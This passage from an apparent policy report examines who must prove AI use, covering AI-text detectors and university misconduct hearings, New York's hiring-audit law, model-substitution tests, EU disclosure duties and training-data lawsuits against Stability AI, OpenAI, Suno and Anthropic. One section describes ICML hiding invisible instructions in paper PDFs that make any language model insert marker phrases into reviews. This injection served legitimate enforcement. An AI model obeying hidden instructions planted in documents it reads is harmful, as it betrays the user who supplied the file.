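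A developer can come close to proving that a particular text was absent from a dataset, and that this dataset produced the model, but only if it prepared before training. A developer that kept only the data can offer a search of it, which is good evidence if an inspector trusts the files. One that deleted the data too has only its employees' word and whatever its invoices and emails show.

### A famous novel, an obscure blog and a photograph

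The position of each side depends heavily on the work. The table assumes that the developer has kept all its training data.

| Work | If the rightsholder must prove use | If the developer must prove non-use |
|---|---|---|
| Famous novel | Often possible with a model that has memorised long passages | Hard, because quotations and pirated copies may be scattered through the data |
| Obscure blog | Very hard, unless the blogger planted a marker that the model picked up | Fairly easy, because few other sites will have copied it |
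| Photograph | Usually hard, though researchers have extracted some images | Possible, but the search must recognise cropped and resized copies |

A blog post that appears once in the training data will rarely be memorised well enough to extract from the model. But the developer can usually tell whether the post was included by searching the data for the blog's address and a few distinctive sentences. Hay and Spier's reasoning about the cost of proof therefore favours putting the burden on the developer, provided it kept the data.

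The former head of Stability AI, quoted by Lemley and Cooper, said that Stable Diffusion compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is an average of one or two bytes per image, far too little to store a recognisable picture. Researchers have extracted some training images from the model, but a typical photographer can't expect hers to be among them. If the model generates a picture in her style, that proves little, and a picture of a landmark she photographed may come from someone else's photograph.

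The famous novel is the opposite case from the blogger's. Its author may be able to extract whole chapters from the model, but an honest developer that deleted every copy it could find would still have thousands of quotations in its data. If a law defined use as training on any passage, that developer could never prove its innocence. Searching the data could give a useful answer if the law instead defined use as training on a substantial part of the book.

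## Undisclosed AI use: detector tests, misconduct hearings and employer audits

Universities that suspect a student of using a chatbot usually have only the essay as evidence, so many use AI-text detectors, which estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. The best detectors now wrongly flag so little human writing that the main objection to them has changed since 2023.

### How often detectors accuse the innocent

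In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and 5 per cent of the American ones (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, *Different Time, Different Language*, 2026). Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector (Liang, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, 2025). The likely reason is that some detectors relied on predictable wording, which is typical of both chatbots and people writing with a limited vocabulary.

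Newer commercial detectors do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. Three of the six admissions cycles came before applicants could realistically have used ChatGPT, so any flag in those years was a mistake. At its strictest setting, the detector GPTZero wrongly flagged between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of those essays, and there was no sign of a higher rate for international applicants.

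*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest error rates. The detector Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged none of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the researchers asked for a verdict, wrongly flagged one. Both caught 97 per cent of texts written entirely by AI. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but Epoch AI, a research group, also found that an earlier version of Pangram wrongly flagged none of 495 human passages. GPTZero also flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction.

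These figures apply only to particular products. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. One detector flagged every manuscript and another almost none. Some groups may still face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from autism forums and 1.5 per cent of posts from general ones. A hearing panel therefore needs to know which detector the university used, including its version and settings.

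### What a flag is worth

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, 5 per cent of them written with AI, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the AI-written ones, or 450 essays. The strength of a flag as evidence then depends on how many of the other 9,500 essays the detector also flags.

| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged | AI essays flagged | Chance that a flagged essay used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
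| 5% | 475 | 450 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 450 | 83% |
| 0.03% | 3 | 450 | 99% |

At a 5 per cent false positive rate, a flag alone does not meet even the civil standard of more likely than not. At 1 per cent it does, but a university that punished every flagged student would wrongly punish about one in six of them. The last row uses roughly the highest false positive rate that is statistically compatible with finding no errors in 9,687 texts. If a detector is that accurate on a university's own essays, its flag is strong evidence that AI produced at least some of the wording.

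The answer also depends on how common AI use is. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged 29 per cent of the essays that Isley and colleagues studied. If 30 per cent of the 10,000 essays used AI, 89 per cent of the flags would be correct even for the detector with a 5 per cent false positive rate. A tribunal that relies on a detector has to assume some rate of cheating, though it seems unfair that the case against one student should get stronger because her classmates cheat.

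The risk of a false positive also grows over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays to a detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate has about a one in three chance of being flagged at least once.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that an institution first decide what share of innocent writers it is willing to accuse, then adjust the detector to stay below that cap. Of the four detectors they tested, only Pangram could meet a cap of 0.5 per cent without missing much more AI text. Such a cap protects innocent students as a group, but the university still needs the calculation in the table to work out how likely it is that a particular flagged student cheated.

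### When the flag is right but the accusation is wrong

A rule may forbid students to have a chatbot write their essays but allow them to use one to improve their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the detectors Pangram and GPTZero could make this distinction, using 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither detector flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After a Gemini model refined the prose of each abstract, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the refined versions, depending on the period, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent.

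After a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, had reworked the AI versions, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4 per cent of them. An author who did her own research and had a chatbot polish the abstract was therefore far more likely to be flagged than someone who had a chatbot write it and then disguised it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors, because Gemini was told to rewrite the prose and not just correct the grammar.

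Some detectors have a "mixed" label for partly AI-written text, but it is much less reliable. When Isley and colleagues counted it as a flag, the share of pre-ChatGPT applicants whom Pangram wrongly flagged at least once rose from under 1 per cent to between 6 and 12 per cent. There is also no agreed definition of AI-edited text. Desai and colleagues mention a benchmark that counts a text as AI prose after edits to a median of 2 per cent of its words, whereas Pangram requires more. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title about a similar rule for academic reviewers.

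A clean result from an AI detector is weak evidence of innocence. Epoch AI showed language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The three detectors it tested missed 10 to 18 per cent of these imitations, and about a quarter of the scientific ones. Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 108 of them as human. A student who answers one detector's flag with another's clean result therefore has weaker evidence than she may think, because a detector tuned to avoid false accusations will miss more AI text.

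### How hearings have placed the burden

In its *Casework note* on AI, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, puts the burden of persuasion on the university. The university has to prove on the balance of probability, meaning more likely than not, that the student did what it accuses her of. It should give her any detector report, weigh the report against other evidence, and consider whether her first language or a disability could explain her style.

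The OIA's decisions follow this approach. In one of its case summaries, a university punished a student for using AI and for getting too much help from an outside tutor. The OIA accepted the finding about the tutor but partly upheld the complaint because the university had not shown what evidence of AI use persuaded its panel. In another case, reported in Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*, the detector Turnitin flagged a postgraduate's essay. The essay also contained references that seemed to be invented, which the student attributed to recording errors. The OIA raised concerns that the university had not explained its reasoning in detail, and the university agreed to reconsider.

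The OIA rejected the student's complaint in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). The student had admitted in a viva (an oral examination) that AI had helped write the dissertation, and had not declared this on the submission form, so the university did not need a detector to prove its case.

American courts usually ask only whether the university reached its decision properly. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), a New York trial court annulled Adelphi University's finding that Orion Newby had used AI in an essay, and ordered the university to clear his record. Adelphi had defended Turnitin as reliable and cited the professor's experience of grading thousands of papers, Newsday reported. The court held that Adelphi's actions had no rational basis and did not substantially follow its own procedures, according to the law firm LCW. Another firm, Steptoe, says the university failed to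 consider Newby's evidence, which deprived him of a meaningful appeal.

The University of Minnesota won a similar dispute. It expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after a faculty committee concluded that he had used AI in an eight-hour exam that prohibited it. A federal court upheld the disciplinary process (LCW, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, 2025). In February 2026, Minnesota's Court of Appeals affirmed the expulsion because substantial evidence supported it (Brown, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, 2026).

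"Substantial evidence" is a lenient test for the university, because a court can uphold a decision that it would not have made itself. In practice, the internal hearing therefore matters most. If the university puts the burden of proof on the student there, she may find it hard to overturn the result in court.

Both universities relied partly on academics' judgement. When Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to assess up to 100 essays each, the officers rated an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A professor's suspicion is therefore useful supporting evidence, but much weaker than a good detector. However, a professor can point to the passages that made her suspicious, which gives the student something specific to answer. General-purpose models can now do this too, but the reasons they give may not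 be what produced the verdict.

### Asking the student for drafts

Karr and colleagues recommend that universities consider a student's drafting history whenever a detector flags her work. The OIA also suggests asking students for notes and drafts. Inviting students to provide them places no burden on anyone, but if a student loses because she has none, the university has given her a burden of production.

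That burden is fair only if honest students can usually meet it. In the earlier example, a detector with a 5 per cent false positive rate flagged 450 AI essays and 475 honest ones. If the university had told students in advance to write in software that saves every version, perhaps 90 per cent of the honest students could produce a convincing history, and 30 per cent of those who used AI could fake one. About 48 honest students and 315 who used AI would then have no history, so a flagged student without one would be 87 per cent likely to have used AI. For a flagged student with a history, the likelihood would be only 24 per cent, and the university should normally drop the case.

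Without the warning, perhaps only 60 per cent of the honest students would have kept a history. The group without one would then include 190 honest students, and the chance that any given student in the group had used AI would fall to 62 per cent, which meets the civil standard but is a poor basis for expelling anyone.

These percentages are invented, and the 30 per cent will probably rise, since a student can retype a chatbot's essay slowly, making a few changes. A student who writes by hand or on a shared computer needs another way to respond, such as a viva about the essay's content. The OIA advises universities to allow for how long ago the student did the work, because an honest student forgets things too. With these precautions, asking for drafts seems a reasonable burden of production. The burden of persuasion should stay with the university, so that the student wins if the drafts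 leave the matter in doubt.

### Hidden markers in peer review

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a way to prove AI use without a detector. For its 2026 conference, it banned some paper reviewers from using language models at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban.

1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
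2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

A review would usually contain both phrases if the reviewer had given the PDF to a chatbot and pasted in its answer, but almost never if she had written the text herself. The organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews covered by the ban at 0.0001.

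They caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 per cent of the total, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers. An ordinary detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate could have flagged about as many of the roughly 80,000 reviews even if nobody had broken the rule. The method works for the same reason as the random numbers that a news publisher can plant in its articles.

The reviewers had explicitly agreed to the ban, so the organisers had to prove only that a reviewer had used a language model. If polishing had been permitted, a marker couldn't have shown whether a reviewer had used the model only for that. A marker also misses anyone who notices the hidden instruction or rewrites the answer, and Agarwal and colleagues expected to catch only the most careless. If a university hid instructions in its essay questions, screen readers might also read them aloud to blind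 students.

Another conference, ICLR, requires authors to disclose their use of language models and rejects papers for extensive undisclosed use. ICLR's organisers say careless use often produces invented references. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, and ICLR holds authors responsible for false claims whether or not they used AI. It can therefore penalise an invented reference without proving that AI produced it, much as American prosecutors charge a ship's crew over a false oil record book when they can't prosecute the spill.

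### Employers that may or may not use hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of yearly bias audits and to tell candidates about the tools. Enforcement began in July 2023. It is uncertain what an audit should presume, and a more basic problem is that outsiders can't tell which employers the law covers.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Finding no audit did not show that an employer had broken the law, because the employer might not use an AI hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, a decision the law leaves largely to employers. Wright and colleagues therefore called the result "null compliance".

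The students' count is equally consistent with few violations or many. If the law covered 10 per cent of the 391 employers, or about 39, and 18 of those posted audits, the other 21 would be violators, or 6 per cent of the 373 employers that posted no audit. If the law covered half of the 391, there would be about 178 violators, or 48 per cent of the 373.

Nearly all the published audits reported results better than the level that American lawyers commonly treat as a warning sign of discrimination. The tools may be fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't cover it. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about unreported tools.

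In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a review of 32 companies, the department had found one possible violation, and the State's auditors found 17 more that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

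Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the department rarely looked for violations on its own initiative but has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. A later State audit criticised the city for a similar weakness, relying on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

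With a small change to Local Law 144, New York City could require every employer above a certain size to post a statement saying whether it uses automated hiring tools and, if it thinks a tool is exempt, explaining why. An employer that posted nothing would then be violating the law, whether or not it used such tools. A false statement would be risky because the software vendor's invoices and customer list could expose it.

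### Paying for one model and getting another

Companies can also hide which AI they use from their customers. A business that pays for access to a particular language model sees only the text it receives. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that the company running the service could substitute a cheaper model, either to save money or by accident. A test that compares the answers with those of the advertised model can give wrong results because honest services run the same model in slightly different ways.

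*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test designed to allow for these differences. It looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any normal randomness setting. The test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model wrote one answer in ten, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 trial settings.

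If 5 per cent of services cheated in this way, a positive result with those error rates would be right only about 34 per cent of the time. Unlike a university with a single essay, the customer can send new questions and test again. A second positive result would raise the figure to about 84 per cent if the errors were independent. But the errors may not be independent, because an honest service with an unusual set-up could trigger the same false alarm every time.

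*AgentProv* (2026) therefore examines behaviour instead of wording. It presents the model with different situations and records which tools, such as web search, the model chooses to use in each. The test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models the researchers tried. A positive result from either test would give a customer a good threshold showing. The service could then reasonably bear a burden of production, since it can log which model answered each request and let an inspector examine the logs.

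### The EU's disclosure duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required several kinds of disclosure since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of these duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to ComplianceHub. The law firm Cobalt reports that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

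Article 50 also requires organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They need not disclose such text if a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception could decide many cases, because a newspaper accused of publishing undisclosed AI articles can reply that an editor read them, and outsiders have no way to check. Article 50 doesn't specify who has to prove the review. A newspaper with that burden would need only a record of who approved each article, which is easy to keep, whereas a regulator would have to prove that nobody read them.

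The marks will help universities less than they might hope. A chatbot's mark in a student's essay would be good evidence that she used the chatbot, but she can remove many kinds of mark by retyping or rewording the text, so an unmarked essay proves very little. Article 50 also doesn't require her to disclose anything to her university, so that duty has to come from the university's own rules.

### Why a student and a company may deserve different rules

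The main argument for putting more of the burden on companies is that they have better records. An employer that screens thousands of applicants has contracts, invoices and system logs, and it can spread the cost of keeping them over all those decisions. A student has only what her word processor saved. If both must prove that they didn't use AI, an honest employer can usually do so by producing its records, but an honest student may have no proof.

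A wrongly accused employer may also have to pay for an unnecessary audit, whereas a wrongly accused student can lose her degree and, if she is studying abroad, her right to stay in the country. A university that can't prove its case can still examine the student in person or supervise her next assignment, but a rejected job applicant can't make the employer do anything comparable.

Size matters more than legal form, however. A shop with four employees that bought a recruitment app may know as little about how the app works as the applicants do, and a rule written for large employers could treat the shop as harshly as a reverse burden would treat the student. The app's vendor is then the better party to ask for records. The amount of proof required should also depend on the penalty. A rule can reasonably require less proof to make a company publish a missing audit than to fine it heavily,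 and a university could ask a student to resubmit an essay on evidence that would not justify expelling her.

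## Lawsuits over training data and where their evidence came from

In the best-known lawsuits over AI training data, the main dispute has rarely been whether the developer used the claimant's work. In most of them, the developer conceded this or its own files showed it. The claimants struggled to prove other facts, such as where the training happened, what the finished model contained and how often ordinary users received copied text.

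### Getty Images and the location of the training

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Published descriptions of its early versions listed LAION-5B, a dataset of links to web images, as a source of training data. Getty alleged that Stability had used 7.3 million of its works for the first version, according to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims in first of its kind* by Bird & Bird, the firm that defended Stability. Stability accepted that at least some of the training images came from Getty's websites, as Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) notes. But UK copyright covers only copying in the UK, so Getty also had to prove that the training took place there.

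Getty inferred that Stability AI had done its training in Britain because it was a British company with developers there. In 2023 Stability asked the court to end the claim early and submitted evidence that all its computing happened abroad, without its British staff. CMS's *High Court dismisses summary judgment application in Getty Images v Stability AI* describes Stability's YouTube and podcast interviews, including remarks about hiring programmers from Ukraine and Russia, that appeared to contradict this evidence. The court let the claim go to trial, but Getty dropped it there in June 2025. The judgment, quoted in Wiggin (2025), found "no evidence" that the training and development took place in the United Kingdom.

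A reversed burden would probably not have saved this claim, because Getty ended up accepting that none of the training occurred in the UK, whereas the judge in the novelist's case cannot tell what happened. A presumption of use would have mattered more to the photographers who license their pictures through Getty. Getty wanted one of them to represent more than 50,000 others, and the judge refused because she would have had to check whether Stability had trained on each licensor's work. She also declined to find how many of Getty's works Stability had used, partly because the evidence did not allow it. Stability had admitted use in general, but a particular photographer would still have had to prove that Stability used their pictures.

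Getty's evidence from the model's outputs was weak too. It had made many of its examples by prompting the model with captions from its own website, or with ChatGPT's rewordings of them. Stability produced a sample of real prompts suggesting that users did not do this, and the judge found no evidence that anyone in Britain had. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over watermarks in three images.

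In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal (Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026 with Getty appeal given*), and the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Getty argues that a model imported into the UK can be an "infringing copy" even if it contains no copy of any picture, as long as making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. If Getty is right, a future claimant will not need to prove where the training happened.

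### Song lyrics as proof of what a model contains

GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were and how the first verse went, and made sure the chatbot did not search the web for the answers. They also set up some custom versions of the chatbot with instructions that it was an expert who could reproduce lyrics correctly and completely. The answers contained the lyrics with some changes, according to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

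The court recorded as undisputed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA used the outputs to prove that the models still contained the songs, not that they had been trained on them. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that the judges were convinced by comparing the original lyrics with answers to simple prompts, and that they ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex.

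The same comparison could help prove training if a developer denied it, but only for widely copied works such as hit songs. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a California case from June 2025, Meta had trained Llama on the claimants' books and did not deny it. Yet the claimants' expert could not get any version of Llama to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the books, even with prompts designed to draw them out.

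OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in a database of AI cases. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). Such liability would also help claimants with evidence, because a rightsholder can prove that an answer infringes without access to the developer's files.

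GEMA won again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno. Proving training was again not the difficulty. According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), Suno had copied the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloading. Suno had also told an American court in 2024 that its training data included essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, so it would have struggled to deny the training in Munich.

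GEMA's staff and lawyers tried to show that the model contained the six disputed works by entering the original lyrics, title and style of each, 338 times in total. They made 176 of these attempts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and each attempt produced two recordings. GEMA said it chose the outputs that showed the infringement most clearly. Even by chance, the closest match among 352 recordings will resemble a song more than a typical one does. A court using such evidence to decide whether a developer had used a song at all should therefore ask to hear the other recordings.

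The court also barred Suno from copying the songs in the United States for training. Unlike Getty, GEMA therefore did not need to show that the training happened in the country where it sued. However, the court's finding that Suno owes damages does not cover the copying in the United States.

### Anthropic's pirated libraries

In August 2024 three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in California. Records that Anthropic disclosed in the lawsuit showed that it had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections such as Library Genesis (LibGen), a fact that chatbot answers could not have revealed. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, an American exception to copyright, but that this did not excuse building a permanent library from pirated copies.

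The ruling made the authors' case much easier to prove, because they only had to show that a book was among the downloads, not what Anthropic had done with the file afterwards. This is close to the presumption discussed earlier, in which a company that downloads a collection is assumed to have trained on it, except that here the download was itself the violation.

The quality of the records then determined who could take part. Judge Alsup allowed a class action for books from LibGen and a second library because their catalogues identified each title well enough to match it to an owner. He refused one for Books3, an older collection that Anthropic had also downloaded, because its records were too poor. Getty's photographers had failed for much the same reason.

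In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, or roughly 3,000 dollars for each of about 482,000 works, and the judge gave preliminary approval that month. Iain Connor, a British lawyer quoted in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’ that fails to create* (Tobitt, 2025), attributed the settlement to Anthropic's admission that it had kept copies of the books. The size of the class must have mattered too. American law lets a court award between 750 and 150,000 dollars for each registered work, depending on how culpable the infringer was. For 482,000 works, that is about 360 million to 72 billion dollars, so Anthropic had good reason to settle even if it expected to do well on appeal.

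### The book datasets that OpenAI deleted

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two datasets called Books1 and Books2 but did not explain where they came from. Authors who sued the company in 2023 learned through disclosure that it had obtained books from LibGen and had deleted the datasets in 2022. OpenAI first said it deleted them because they were no longer used, but later argued that its reasons were confidential communications with its lawyers.

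In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disclosure in the New York cases against OpenAI, ordered the company to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some with its lawyers. She thought OpenAI could not offer an innocent explanation while keeping the evidence about it secret. OpenAI said it would appeal.

The authors want a jury to infer that OpenAI deleted the books because it knew it had no right to them. That inference about the company's state of mind can raise the maximum award from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. The authors have less need for an inference about what the files contained, because they have other evidence that the books came from LibGen, and copies of LibGen's catalogue still circulate.

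The authors would also struggle to get an adverse inference about the datasets' contents under the federal rule on lost electronic records. OpenAI deleted the datasets about a year before the first authors sued, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the company already foresaw a lawsuit and meant to deprive them of the evidence. The disputed messages could settle both points. If an employee wrote in 2022 that the files had to be deleted before authors found out, the message would establish the motive and show that the company expected to be sued. Messages about freeing up storage would support OpenAI. Without an order to produce the messages, the authors would be trying to prove motive from the deletion alone, as Richard Hoffer tried to do with his missing taser video.

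### The New York Times and other people's conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It attached 100 examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages from its articles, usually when prompted with the article's opening. It could also point to public datasets in which its website featured prominently. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use.

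OpenAI's answer questioned whether ordinary users ever see such output, the same doubt that defeated most of Getty's examples. It mostly did not address whether OpenAI had trained on the articles. Only OpenAI had the conversations that could settle what ordinary users see, and it normally deleted them within 30 days of a user's request.

In May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and the order covered even conversations they had deleted, although it exempted some business customers. OpenAI challenged the order as a threat to users' privacy and lost in June. The general duty to save new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep those it had already saved.

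The parties then fought over how many conversations the claimants could see. The claimants had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the claimants' works. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

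OpenAI said that 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. By that figure, only about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations the claimants would receive were relevant. The claimants had a reason to want the rest too, because estimating how often a chatbot copies articles also requires conversations in which it doesn't. The irrelevant conversations might also help OpenAI by showing that people use ChatGPT for other things. But even with names removed, the conversations could still reveal what people had told ChatGPT about their health or marriages, and those people had no part in the lawsuit. To protect them, the court relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and confidentiality rules.

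A presumption that OpenAI had trained on the articles would not have spared users this, because the logs are evidence of the model's output and of harm to the newspaper's market. OpenAI could have chosen which conversations to analyse only if a rule had put the burden on it to show how rarely it copies articles, and the claimants would then have needed a way to check its choice.

### What companies and insiders have said

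Public statements are the easiest evidence to get, and several cases started from them. Getty learned from descriptions of Stable Diffusion that the model was trained on LAION-5B, and authors suing Meta could read in the paper on its first Llama model that the training data included Books3. Slaughter and May's *High Court refuses to throw out Getty Images IP infringement claim against* mentions an interview with Stability's chief executive as part of the evidence that kept Getty's training claim alive. Such remarks are more useful for reaching disclosure than for winning the case, since an executive promoting a product may speak loosely.

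Developers' own disclosures have become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built the training dataset, citing competition and safety. Fear of lawsuits may not have been the reason, but a developer that publishes its data sources gives claimants more to start from than one that doesn't.

Insiders have contributed little to these cases so far. In October 2024 Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped gather training data, told The New York Times that he believed the company's use of copyrighted material was unlawful. In November the newspaper's lawyers named him as someone likely to have relevant documents, but he died that month, before he could testify. In the other cases the decisive evidence came from files and formal admissions, although an employee who knew which files existed could have saved the claimants much searching.

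### Whether American disclosure makes a shifted burden unnecessary

If the developer kept a list of titles, the novelist would be better off suing it in the United States. Once her complaint survived the first challenge, she could ask for all documents about pirate libraries without knowing whether any existed. EU courts can also order a party to produce evidence in a copyright case, under the Enforcement Directive of 2004. But the claimant must first support her claim with whatever evidence is reasonably available and then specify what she wants, which is hard to do for an internal message she has never heard of.

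German courts partly make up for this. Under section 138 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a party must answer its opponent's factual allegations, and the court treats any it does not contest as admitted. A party also generally cannot plead ignorance of its own conduct. These rules may help explain why GEMA did not have to prove that OpenAI and Suno had trained on its songs. They help a claimant when the developer knows what it trained on and is unwilling to lie to a court, but not when it wrongly believes it never used an obscure novel. If the developer is based in the United States, a European claimant can also ask an American court for evidence to use in European proceedings.

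Where records exist, the argument for shifting the burden is therefore stronger in much of continental Europe than in the United States. England is closer to the American position, and Getty learned through disclosure there that its training claim was wrong.

Disclosure is of little use to claimants who cannot afford it. Getty said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single company, and asked governments for stronger transparency rules. Its case took almost three years to reach judgment and involved ten interim hearings. The New York Times reported spending $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024. That year, its lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI had set up. OpenAI's engineers then erased some of the results, apparently by accident. GEMA obtained a judgment against OpenAI about a year after sending a warning letter,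 in a case where the model's outputs were easy to obtain and the defendants did not contest the training.

No novelist would spend that much to recover 3,000 dollars. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* could afford disclosure because American law also offers class actions and fixed awards for each work, so lawyers found it worthwhile to take the case at their own risk. GEMA plays a similar role in Germany by suing on behalf of many songwriters. A country that copied American disclosure without some way of pooling claims would mostly help companies the size of Getty. For a single author with a small claim, a presumption could be worth more than a right to search the developer's files, because it costs her much less to use.

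### The cases nobody brought

In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, a summary from the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance, Harfield (2026) counted eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month. Neither such counts nor the claimants' success in court measures how often developers use works without permission.

Suppose 100 developers trained on pirated books, and ten of them left evidence that an outsider could find. Authors sue those ten and win eight cases. The court records would be the same if only 12 developers had trained on pirated books and the same ten had left evidence. We can therefore learn from the lawsuits how cases go when there is evidence to start from, such as a hit song that the chatbot reproduces or a dataset named in a research paper, but not how many other developers broke the rule.

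The works in these cases are also unusual. "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and the archive of The New York Times appear all over the web, unlike a typical book or photograph. *Bartz* covered hundreds of thousands of ordinary books, but only because Anthropic had kept catalogued copies of them. An author with a weak suspicion and no documents will usually not sue, whether or not she is right, so the absence of a lawsuit is weak evidence that a developer followed the rules.

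## Bills that would presume a work was used in training

A bill before the French parliament would create a presumption of use to help authors who suspect that a developer used their work but have too little evidence to prove it. Senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues introduced it in December 2025, after government-backed talks between rightsholders and AI companies had failed. In his report on the bill for the National Assembly, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026), Emmanuel Maurel calls the presumption second best to full transparency about training data, which only the EU could impose.

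The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the official template asks only for the 10 per cent of internet domains from which the provider took the most content. Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that copied text from 2 million domains would list 200,000 of them. An obscure site with a pirated copy of the novelist's book would probably be among the other 1.8 million. Even if the developer listed the site, she would learn only that the developer took something from it.

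### What a French court would presume

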